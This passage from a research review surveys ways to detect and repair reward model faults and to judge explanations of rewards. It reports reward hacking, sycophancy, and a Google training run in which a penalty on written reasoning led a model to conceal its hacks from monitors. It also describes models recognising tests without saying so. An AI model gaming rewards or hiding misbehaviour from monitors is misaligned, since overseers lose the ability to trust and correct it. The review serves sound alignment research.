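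To build the repair data, GPT-4o took existing human preference pairs and wrote one of the faults into the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. A separate call to GPT-4o checked that the preferred answer was still better and that only the rejected one showed the fault. This gave 811 corrective pairs for FsfairX, 775 for RM-Mistral-7B and 528 for a small Skywork model. He and colleagues mixed these with equal numbers of ordinary pairs and trained each reward model further.

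Any additional training might improve a reward model, so they also trained a control version of each one on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test for behaviour related to reward hacking, and JudgeBench tests general ability to evaluate answers.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
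| FsfairX | none | 70.22 | 62.59 | 58.57 |
| | ordinary pairs | 74.77 | 65.13 | 59.43 |
| | with corrective pairs | 77.84 | 70.41 | 60.29 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | none | 70.22 | 69.04 | 63.51 |
| | ordinary pairs | 76.22 | 70.10 | 61.60 |
| | with corrective pairs | 78.70 | 74.54 | 62.18 |
| Skywork 1.7B | none | 76.94 | 75.77 | 70.69 |
| | ordinary pairs | 77.56 | 76.36 | 71.47 |
| | with corrective pairs | 77.97 | 76.64 | 70.29 |

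On RewardHackBench, the FsfairX model gained 7.62 points and the control gained 4.55, so about 60% of the improvement needed no explanations. That share was about the same for the Skywork model and 71% for RM-Mistral-7B. Explanations made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they account for about two thirds of the gain for FsfairX and four fifths for RM-Mistral-7B. The Skywork model started with the highest scores and barely benefited. Its 0.41-point advantage over the control on RewardHackBench is too small to mean much without repeated training runs.

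The check on the corrective pairs may create a new problem. Only the rejected answer in each pair has the polished wording, so polish perfectly predicts rejection in these pairs. This is a spurious correlation in the opposite direction, and the reward model could learn from it to mark down polish wherever it occurs. The ordinary pairs in the mixture should limit this, but a better safeguard would be to add pairs in which the better answer is the polished one.

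### Searching for faults directly

An explainer describes one pair at a time. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead search for a behaviour that raises scores across a whole topic. For a behaviour A, they rewrite answers so that each exists in a version with A and a version without it, and compute two averages:

- R(A) is the average difference in score between the version with A and the version without it.
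- J(A) is the share of pairs in which a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with A, counting ties as half.

A behaviour A is a fault if it raises the score (R(A) > 0) but the judge rates it as a change for the worse (J(A) < 0.5). A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes candidate behaviours. Over several rounds, the search keeps the candidates that do best on the two measures and asks a language model for variations on them.

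One search, on questions about the assistant's political opinions, began with an answer that happened to contain a typo. The first candidate attribute, "minor spelling or typographical errors", lowered the score by 0.40. A variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91 and led to triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41 although the judge preferred them in only 3% of pairs. Someone listing attributes to check would be very unlikely to include triple spaces.

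These tests used the reward model Skywork-V2-8B, which topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate faults in seven of them. Ten of the faults held up on new prompts. Following a lead from the search, Wang and colleagues found a more worrying fault with questions about events that never happened. Adding specific invented details raised the score by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred the invented details in only 16% of pairs.

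Faults can also be limited to certain topics. The same model gave higher scores to lists when users asked for how-to guides, but not across a broad mixture of prompts, so an average over all prompts can hide a fault. The search can't easily find a behaviour that never appears in the sampled answers. In tests where the researchers planted faults, the language model proposed the right one most often when some of the sampled answers showed it and others didn't.

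Wang and colleagues find faults without repairing them, and some of these faults may never do harm. For example, a language model that almost never writes triple spaces may not learn during training to use them to get a higher reward.

### Correcting scores inside the reward model

Once developers know about a fault, they may be able to correct it without retraining. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compare the average of h for answers that have some feature with its average for answers that lack it. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p for the feature. They then remove that direction before scoring:

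h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component along p. ReCouPLe splits its representation of a trajectory the same way, but there the part along the reason is meant to determine the choice.

Suppose p = (0.6, 0.8) represents length, and the score is the first number plus half the second. A short answer with h = (2, 1) scores 2.5, and a longer version with h = (2.6, 1.8) scores 3.5. Removing p turns both lists into (0.8, −0.6), so both answers now score 0.5 and length no longer affects the score. But if correct answers also differed from wrong ones along p, the correction would erase that difference too.

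Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the Skywork model with the triple spaces. They found that three kinds of fault respond to this simple correction:

- **Length.** An older model scored long answers too highly. Several newer ones had the opposite fault and were less likely to choose a correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently went too far. The correction reduced the fault in both directions.
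- **Uncertainty.** Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. The correction weakened this penalty in all five models.
- **Position.** The models favoured answers in particular places in a list of options. The correction substantially reduced this in three of the five.

These corrections cost little general ability. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before and between 69.3% and 70.1% after.

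Sycophancy, agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right, proved harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models scored agreement with the wrong suggestion above the correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this error without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other damage. They classed both sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models as too entangled for the method.

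A newer method does report less sycophancy. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, start from a fixed list of attributes such as length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They edit w, the weights that turn h into a score. For an attribute with direction C, the new weights are

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

When λ and α are both 1 and the directions match, this gives the same scores as removing the direction from h. The methods differ in how they choose what to remove. Liu and colleagues set a separate strength λ for each attribute, limiting how much the edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary preferences. For each new set of answers, they then select the attributes that most influence the scores, without knowing which answers people preferred.

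Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias. The better of two retraining methods raised it by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points. The 18-point gain was on a test built from users' votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, about what guessing would achieve.

Liu and colleagues also trained two language models with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the models' answers for sycophancy. For a small Llama model, the rating was 0.06 before training, 0.11 after training with the original reward and 0.03 after training with the edited one. For a Qwen model, the ratings were 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04. Answers were also less wordy with the edited rewards, and their rated quality was about the same or higher.

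This doesn't contradict the negative result from Fein and colleagues, who required a correction to preserve agreement with users who were right. Liu and colleagues rated sycophancy in ordinary answers, where it was already rare, and did not measure whether the trained models still agreed with users who were right. A reward that discouraged all agreement might score well on their measure.

The gains are hard to compare with those of RewardExplainer. Both papers test RM-Mistral-7B on JudgeBiasBench, but they report different starting scores for the unmodified model. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 13.4 points from 63.2, and He and colleagues report a gain of 5.5 points from 69.0. Methods with a fixed list need someone to name the faults first. This includes the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which corrects five stylistic biases,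 including answer length and the number of paragraphs, while the reward model is in use. An explainer or an automated search could name the faults instead.

### Writing new penalties during training

All these methods repair a reward model before anyone trains a language model on it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for faults during that training with a method called Dynalize. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

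reward = r(x, y) − λ × (number of current penalties that y triggers)

where r is the reward model's score and λ is 0.5. The formula has the same shape as the one in ITERS, but language models now do the work that ITERS gave to a user. Every five training steps, a large model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the answers that scored above average for their prompt and adds at most one new penalty, written as a short description. A smaller model checks every answer against the whole list. A penalty lapses when no sampled answer triggers it any longer.

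Suppose one answer scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties, while another scores 0.9 and triggers none. The penalties reduce the first answer's reward to 0.4, so training now strengthens the second answer's behaviour instead of the first's.

Baldo and colleagues trained a language model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. The reward model for counselling was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the one for stories on the preferences of readers. An external benchmark for each task measured quality, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

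| | Counselling, best point | Counselling, after 200 steps | Stories, best point | Stories, after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the reward model was used alone, its score kept rising while the quality of the answers fell, which is reward hacking. Quality peaked higher with penalties and then fell much less.

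The faults were often repetitive habits. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These habits are faults only when repeated across many answers, so a reward model that scores answers one at a time cannot detect them, and a person comparing two answers would have little reason to object. Dynalize can find them because it examines many answers together.

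In counselling, Dynalize mainly improved how natural the replies sounded. Late in training, it scored 3.66 on the benchmark's scale for natural, non-formulaic communication, compared with 2.52 for the reward model alone. The difference in clinical accuracy and competence was much smaller, 3.73 against 3.54.

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether repairing the reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They used the faults found in counselling to build about 15,000 new preference pairs, in which the preferred answer triggered no penalty and the rejected answer triggered at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs, retrained the reward model on the combined data, and used it to train the language model again.

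Quality again rose and then fell while the score kept rising. GLM 5.2 found 15 faults in the new run, most of them different from the original 20. The retrained reward model's accuracy on test pairs, the usual measure, was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before, so it did not reveal the problem.

One new fault was excessive brevity, with replies as short as "Night." or "Talk soon." Many of the original faults had involved long-winded replies, so the reward model may have learned from the new pairs that shorter is better, much as the newer models in the study by Fein and colleagues penalised correct but wordy answers. The corrective pairs in RewardExplainer are one-sided in the same way.

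This test seriously challenges the idea of repairing a reward model once with a list of its faults. Ruling out some wrong rewards leaves others that fit the data, as with the car and the dogs, and training pushes a language model toward whichever of them yields the most reward. Because He and colleagues did not train a language model on their repaired rewards, their benchmark gains don't show whether the repair would hold up under that training.

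The test is also limited to one repair of one reward model. The preferred answers in the new pairs had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new data could have passed on faults that GLM 5.2 had not yet noticed. Fresh judgements from psychologists might have produced a more robust reward model. Dynalize itself never finishes the repair, because it needs a judge for every answer throughout training and can only penalise a habit that has already begun to spread.

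### Who decides that a behaviour is a fault?

A reward model may score an answer higher when it becomes more polite, cautious or detailed. To tell whether this is a fault, someone has to compare the change in score with what people want, and these studies often use a language model instead of a person for this comparison.

He and colleagues rely on people the most, because they look for faults only where the reward model disagreed with a human choice. But people choose between whole answers. If a person chose one answer because it was factually correct, any behaviour that raised the other answer's score is treated as a possible fault, even if the person liked that behaviour. GPT-5.5 then selects which possible faults to keep, and GPT-4o checks whether each corrective pair is sound.

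In the automated search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 defines what counts as undesirable, and the researchers remove candidates they think people would not mind. Even so, their 17 candidates include suggesting a mental health professional to someone whose belief in a conspiracy theory is causing distress. Many people would want an assistant to do that, at least sometimes.

Context also matters for statements of uncertainty. He and colleagues list an invented confidence range as a fault because it makes an answer seem more credible than it is. Fein and colleagues treat the penalty on "I'm not entirely sure" as a fault because it discourages honesty. Both can be right, but judging a particular case requires knowing whether the uncertainty is real, which the wording alone doesn't show.

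Dynalize gives a language model the most authority, since GLM 5.2 both writes the penalties and judges the benchmarks. The measured gains could therefore reflect that model's own preferences. Baldo and colleagues checked this for counselling by having two other language models rate the same conversations. Late in training, Dynalize's advantage was 0.45 points in GLM 5.2's ratings, and 0.46 and 0.64 in the other models' ratings. The result therefore doesn't depend on one judge, although all three could share preferences that patients or psychologists don't have.

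Some of the penalties may override what the counselling reward model learned from clinical psychologists. One penalises a counsellor who introduces an observation as a hunch and invites the patient to correct it. Another penalises explaining why a technique works. A psychologist might defend either habit in moderation, or might agree that the trained model overused it. The counselling list has only 20 short descriptions, which a few psychologists could review in an afternoon, but Baldo and colleagues do not report asking any to review it.

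## What if the explanation is false, or the system is trained to please with it?

Some explanations are calculated from the reward function. REVEALE's gradients, for example, cannot change unless the reward function does. A calculated explanation can still be correct about one state and misleading about others. Other explanations are text written by a language model, such as a reward model's critique of two answers. Training can change this text without changing the reward or behaviour it describes, and the text can be false even about the specific case it discusses.

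### Approving the words without changing the reward

Suppose the self-driving car has learned a reward with weights of −2 for driving on towards a pedestrian and 0 for driving on towards a dog. Its owner intends −1 for each. A separate text generator explains why the car stopped. It writes "I stop for pedestrians" 70% of the time and "I stop for pedestrians and dogs" 30% of the time. The owner approves only the sentence that mentions dogs, and training raises its probability to 95%.

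The reward's weights play no part in producing the sentences, so this training leaves them at (−2, 0). The car still gets no penalty for driving on towards a lone dog, and the fault is now harder to find because the owner rejected the true sentence.

Feedback on the weights themselves works differently. If the owner supplies (−1, −1) as the correct explanation, the explanation loss could be

(w₁ + 1)² + (w₂ + 1)²

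where w₁ is the pedestrian weight and w₂ is the dog weight. At (−2, 0) the loss is 2. A training step that moves each weight by a quarter of the loss's slope gives (−1.5, −0.5), and the next gives (−1.25, −0.75). The loss can fall only if the reward changes, and the lone dog now counts. REVEALE's explanation loss relies on the same connection.

Just and colleagues' method falls between these two cases. One network learns both the reward and the reasons, so training on the reasons may improve the reward, but the loss does not require this. RewardExplainer keeps its explainer separate from the reward model, so only the later training on corrective pairs could repair the reward model.

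### An exact attribution can fit several rewards

A gradient describes only small changes around one state. Two popular methods account for larger changes by starting from a scene with no features. SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in reward that each one causes. Integrated gradients introduces all the features gradually and at the same time, and averages each feature's gradient along the way. Both methods are complete, meaning their attributions add up to the difference in reward between the empty scene and the real one. Both are also linear, so the attribution for a sum of two rewards is the sum of their attributions.

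These properties don't prevent errors when a reward depends on two features jointly. As before, p is 1 when a pedestrian is present, d is 1 when a dog is present, and each is 0 otherwise. The three rewards below all give −2 for driving on in the recorded scene, where both are present, and 0 on an empty road.

| Reward for driving on | Gradient in the recorded scene | SHAP and integrated gradients in the recorded scene | Reward with a lone dog |
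|---|---|---|---|
| −2pd (penalty only if both are present) | (−2, −2) | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| −2(p + d − pd) (penalty if either is present) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| −p − d (separate penalties) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −1 |

Under −2pd, adding the dog to an empty road doesn't change the reward, and adding it after the pedestrian lowers the reward by 2, so SHAP gives the dog the average, −1. Under −2(p + d − pd), the dog lowers the reward by 2 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so SHAP again gives it −1. Integrated gradients also gives the dog −1 under both rewards. As both features increase together from 0 to 1, the dog's gradient at level α is −2α under the first reward and −2(1 − α) under the second, and both average to −1.

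The attributions in every row are exact and correctly add up to −2. But a car with the first reward drives on towards a lone dog, while a car with either of the others has a reason to stop. A person ranking these explanations would have no basis for preferring one. The gradients differ, but they are easy to misread.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. For any moderately rich class of models, which neural networks easily satisfy, a complete and linear attribution method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The result covers identifying spurious features, which the car's owner needs to do. It does not show that such methods always fail, and it does not apply to a reward known to be linear.

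Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that once someone has defined the question precisely, evaluating the model many times can work better than a complex attribution method. For the car, the owner can ask for the reward with the pedestrian removed. The three rewards give 0, −2 and −1, so this one query distinguishes them. With 20 features, removing each one in turn takes 20 evaluations, and removing every pair takes another 190. A program can do this without anyone thinking of lone dogs beforehand. Trying every combination would take about a million evaluations. Raw pixels are harder, because removing a dog from an image means deciding what to put in its place.

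### From image classifiers to learned rewards

Work on image classifiers had already raised a more basic doubt about whether some attribution methods depend on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. One replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. The other compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which the network can only memorise. If the map barely changes, it cannot be explaining what the network learned.

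Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any model or training data. The maps had seemed convincing because they outlined the object in the picture.

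Viewers could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients maps after several layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But with the signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Showing only absolute values can therefore hide the loss of most of the information in a map. REVEALE's saliency maps also drop the sign, which was the information missing in DogWalk.

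Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute some of these conclusions in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argue that the image tasks confounded the tests, and they built simple tasks to show that some apparent failures may be artifacts. For example, if a picture contains only a bird, a trained network and a random one might both depend mainly on the bird's pixels, so similar maps could be correct for both. Failing the tests is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. Passing them is also not strong evidence for a method, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still leave several rewards indistinguishable, as in the car example.

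*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* applied saliency maps to learned rewards. The researchers trained networks to predict the true reward directly, which should be easier than learning from people's noisy judgements. In one grid world, a goal appears in one of two corners and the agent earns 1 for covering it. The gradients showed that the learned reward depended mainly on the image after the agent's move, although the image before the move is needed to tell where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the network was predicting 1 whenever no goal was visible, since an agent standing on the goal hides it. They confirmed this with inputs they made by hand. The predicted reward was close to 1 when they deleted the goal, and close to 0 when they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two.

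Anyone reading those maps would have good reason to reject this reward. Yet in a new world with two goals, agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The fault would become serious in a world with an object that removes the goals, because the agent would head for that object and earn nothing.

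A similar thing happened in Seaquest, an Atari game in which the learned reward turned out to depend on the score display, the feature that the map had marked as most important. When the researchers removed the display, the learned reward became much noisier, but the gap between agents trained on it and agents trained on the true reward did not widen. With the display, agents trained on the learned reward earned 712 points, or 41% of what agents trained on the true reward earned. Without the display, they earned 540 points, or 58% of what agents trained on the true reward earned under the same condition.

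A faithful explanation of a reward can therefore cause a false alarm about a difference that never affects behaviour. Missing a real problem is more dangerous, and the paper warns that its methods could create a false sense of security because they are not guaranteed to reveal problems.

### Reasons that match a person's may still be false

A generative reward model writes its critique before its verdict, so the critique can influence the verdict. In the car example, the text generator had no such influence on the reward. But a critique's influence can be weak. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the verdicts began to contradict the critiques, much as the car's sentences changed while its reward stayed the same.

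A critique can agree with human reasons and still not be faithful. Suppose a reward model scores longer answers higher, and in one pair the longer answer is also more accurate. Human annotators preferred that answer for its accuracy. A critique that cites accuracy would match their reason but misstate why the model scored the answer higher.

| The critique's reason | Matches the human reason | Describes what decided the verdict |
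|---|---|---|
| "It is more accurate" | yes | no |
| "It is longer" | no | yes |

A training method that rewards matching reasons favours the first critique. This could improve the reward model, if writing about accuracy leads it to check accuracy. The training could also just remove the one critique that would have exposed the fault.

Telling these outcomes apart requires an intervention, such as shortening the accurate answer without removing any facts, or replacing the critique's point about accuracy, to see whether the verdict changes. RewardExplainer's add-and-remove test uses the first kind of edit. The evidence is less direct for reward models that write critiques. Lai and colleagues got better average results by rewarding matching reasons, which suggests that this training changed the verdicts as well as the prose.

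### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google has published figures on what can happen when training puts pressure on the text itself. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks. The numbers come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

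- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the text had become. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 went unmentioned. If the number of hacks grew in line with the features of the solutions, there would be 126 at the end, with 46 unmentioned. Hidden hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

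Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the decline.

Training could reduce such a penalty by making the model either hack less or mention hacking less, and in this run it made the model mention hacking less. A person who keeps rejecting a system's written explanations until one sounds right applies the same kind of pressure. If training can change the explanation more easily than the behaviour, the person gets a more agreeable explanation of the same fault.

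The analogy has limits. Google studied one small run that was not part of any production model. The model wrote the text while working on a task, not to explain a reward to a person for approval, and nobody checked whether the text was true. Feedback that also rewarded accurate confessions might have had a different effect.

Google has a policy of not training directly against its monitors, so that a model's reasoning stays useful for finding misbehaviour. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the policy in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thinks companies that follow such policies have probably not put enough pressure on the reasoning to make monitoring much worse, though monitoring is getting harder for other reasons. Under the same policy, people could read written explanations of a reward to find faults, but could not train the system on their approval of those explanations. They would have to correct any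 faults in another way, such as with new preference data.

Google's result doesn't apply directly to feedback on gradients, because a gradient cannot change while the reward function stays the same. For a linear reward, changing the gradient means changing the weights, and so the penalty for a lone dog. A neural network has more room to evade the feedback. Consider this reward for driving on:

R = −2p + p(p − 1) + d(1 − d)

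In the recorded scene, where p and d are both 1, the reward's gradient is (−1, −1), the explanation that the car's owner wanted. But the terms p(p − 1) and d(1 − d) are zero whenever p and d are 0 or 1, as they are in every real scene, so the reward there is just −2p and the car ignores lone dogs. The gradient correctly describes how the reward changes as d falls from 1 to 0.99, but a real dog is either present or absent, so d is never 0.99.

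This reward is contrived, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything like it. In REVEALE's two neural-network domains, gradient feedback improved behaviour in the test worlds. It would still be worth running a simple check, such as removing the dog from the recorded scene. The reward stays at −2, which shows that the dog doesn't affect it.

### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can also avoid relying on what a model writes about itself by translating its activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally, into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with three copies of a language model. They take activations from one copy, which they leave unchanged. They train a second to describe each activation and a third to reconstruct the activation from that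 description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than descriptions that please people.

The descriptions don't have to be true, because the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note. A false sentence still works if the reconstructing copy has learned which numbers it stands for. The descriptions did become more informative during training, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of one that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but a false statement about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to check, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in the descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

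Even so, the descriptions can recover information that written reasoning leaves out. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the time the descriptions showed signs that the model recognised the test, although its reasoning never mentioned this. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated auditor to identify the motivation without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens, so the method requires too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training.

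Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing even where nobody penalises written reasoning. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

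These tools are also for detection only. The model that supplies the activations stays frozen while the other two copies train, so approving or rejecting a description cannot change the model it describes.

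## Can people judge explanations and give their real reasons?

A faithful explanation helps correct a reward only if someone reads it and sees what is wrong. No person did this in the experiments on REVEALE and ITERS. A person would have to look at a set of weights, work out how the system will behave, and compare that with what they want. People who explain their own preferences also have to know what caused them, and psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people know this.

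### Six ways to explain a reward

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) sorts explanations of linear rewards into six kinds. Three describe the reward through its features, and three show behaviour. The last column shows each kind applied to the self-driving car.

| Kind of explanation | What the person sees | For the car |
|---|---|---|
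| Full reward | Every feature and its weight | Pedestrian −1, dog −1, plastic bag 0, and so on |
| Subset of features | Only the most important weights | Pedestrian −1, dog −1 |
| Abstraction | Features grouped under a broader concept | Living things −1, litter 0 |
| Demonstrations | The best and worst trajectories under the reward | One clip of stopping, one of driving on |
| Policy summary | What the agent does in the states that matter most | Clips of crossings, none of empty roads |
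| Decomposed reward | The future reward that each feature contributes to an action | Driving on: −1 from the dog, +0.2 from time saved |

A policy summary needs a rule for choosing states. Sanneman and Shah use one from earlier work:

importance of a state = Q(best action) − Q(worst action)

Q is the total future reward the agent expects after taking an action. The gap in Q between actions is small on an empty road and large at a crossing full of people. But Q comes from the agent's own reward. For a car that has learned to ignore lone dogs, Q is nearly the same whether it stops for one or drives on, so the rule would rate that scene as unimportant and probably leave it out of the summary, even though the scene shows the fault the person is looking for.

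Sanneman and Shah also propose four tests of whether someone has understood a reward. The person describes the reward in their own words, picks the relevant features from a list and weights them, chooses the better of several trajectories, or demonstrates the best behaviour themselves. The first two tests use the same kind of score:

score = items in both the person's answer and the true reward / items in either

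Suppose the true order of importance is pedestrian, dog, bag, which contains three pairwise comparisons. A person who swaps the pedestrian and the dog gets two of these right and one wrong. Counting comparisons alone, there are four distinct comparisons across the two orders, and two appear in both, so the score is 0.5.

For demonstrations, a later version of the score is

score = 1 − (R(best) − R(person's)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

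If the best possible trajectory earns 10, the worst earns −5 and the person's earns 7, the score is 0.8. The 2021 version divided by the best trajectory's reward alone, which fails when every reward is a penalty. If the best trajectory earns −2 and the person's earns −4, that version gives a score of 2, although a perfect score is supposed to be 1.

In a doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four such measures on human participants and found two underlying components. One is how well the person's features and weights match the agent's, and the other is how well the resulting behaviour matches. Someone may therefore be able to recite the weights and still misjudge what the agent will do. Sanneman uses "transparent value alignment" to mean the whole two-way process, in which an agent infers a person's goals and keeps the person informed of what it has inferred.

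### What people understood

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah varied complexity by changing the number of features in the reward. Showing the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, and abstractions supported understanding better than all the remaining kinds of explanation. The results did not support their prediction that examples of behaviour would work better than features in complex settings. With more features, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Full or nearly full information also added to the workload. In the most complex settings, abstractions were associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

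Sanneman's thesis extended the experiments to people doing several tasks at once and to teams of several agents. The results again suggested a trade-off between giving people complete information and keeping their workload low. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but they had to suit the domain and the user.

The car example shows why the choice of abstraction matters. Averaging over "living things" gives −1 for both the intended weights (−1, −1) and the pedestrian-only weights (−2, 0), so a person who sees only the average cannot tell the two rewards apart. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measure this loss of information as distortion, the average squared error when someone guesses each feature's reward from its group. The distortion is 0 for the intended weights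 and 1 for the pedestrian-only weights, since each guess is wrong by 1.

Their method chooses the groups automatically by maximising

I(reward; group) − β × I(feature; group)

I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours groups that predict the reward, and the second penalises complexity, which is 0 bits when everything is in one group, about 1 bit for two groups of equal size and about 3 bits for eight. A larger β gives coarser groups.

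Sanneman and colleagues tested the method on 51 people in a grid world and 47 in a task of collecting coloured samples. They excluded six people from the grid world and two from the sample task for failing attention checks or giving incomplete answers. In the grid world, each of 25 squares had a reward between −1 and 1. Participants saw a heat map that divided the squares into one to eight regions, ranked squares by importance, and drew the best route they could. Some maps grouped squares by position instead of reward, so that distortion could vary while complexity stayed the same. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

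| Reward explained | Ranking score and distortion | Demonstration score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smoothly varying rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smoothly varying rewards | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, stepped rewards | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

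More distorted explanations went with worse understanding, and more complex ones with a higher workload. In the grid world, the link between complexity and workload became significant once Sanneman and colleagues pooled both rewards and allowed for differences between participants. In the colour task, however, distortion did not predict how well people could act on the explanation. They connect this to the more complicated pictures.

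Scores on the two kinds of understanding also differed in the grid world. At zero distortion, the fitted line for demonstrations gives 1.02, about the maximum, while the line for rankings gives 0.35. A person who put half of all pairs in the right order would score 0.33. Ties may explain part of the low ranking score, but people seem to have used the map to plan good routes without being able to tell reliably which of two squares was worth more. A judge in REVEALE needs something closer to this ability to compare values, because the rankings of attributions depend on the relative sizes of weights.

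Attributions have had mixed results with people as well. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) divided 124 people into four groups, which watched an agent play a simple strategy game with saliency maps, bars showing the decomposed reward, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both was significantly better than the group that saw neither at describing how the agent decided.

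In all of these studies, participants learned a reward that somebody else had chosen. They did not have to compare it with a goal of their own or decide how to correct it.

### Explaining a reward by contrast

Many learned rewards have no readable weights, so they can only be explained through behaviour. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* shows a person a stretch of the trained agent's behaviour beside an alternative that starts in the same state but continues with different actions, along with the average learned reward of each. Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, gives the example of a car that earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving. A viewer might guess that the reward penalises swerving, or getting close to the other lane, and could then supply new demonstrations if that guess revealed a fault in the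 reward.

An agent could do countless other things from any state, so Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert score each candidate pair on six criteria:

- Validity: the two rewards differ a lot.
- Proximity: the two trajectories are otherwise similar.
- Diversity: the pair is unlike those the person has already seen.
- State importance: the pair starts where the agent strongly favours some actions over others.
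- Realisticness: the alternative earns a high learned reward, so an agent trained on that reward might plausibly do it.
- Sparsity: both trajectories are short.

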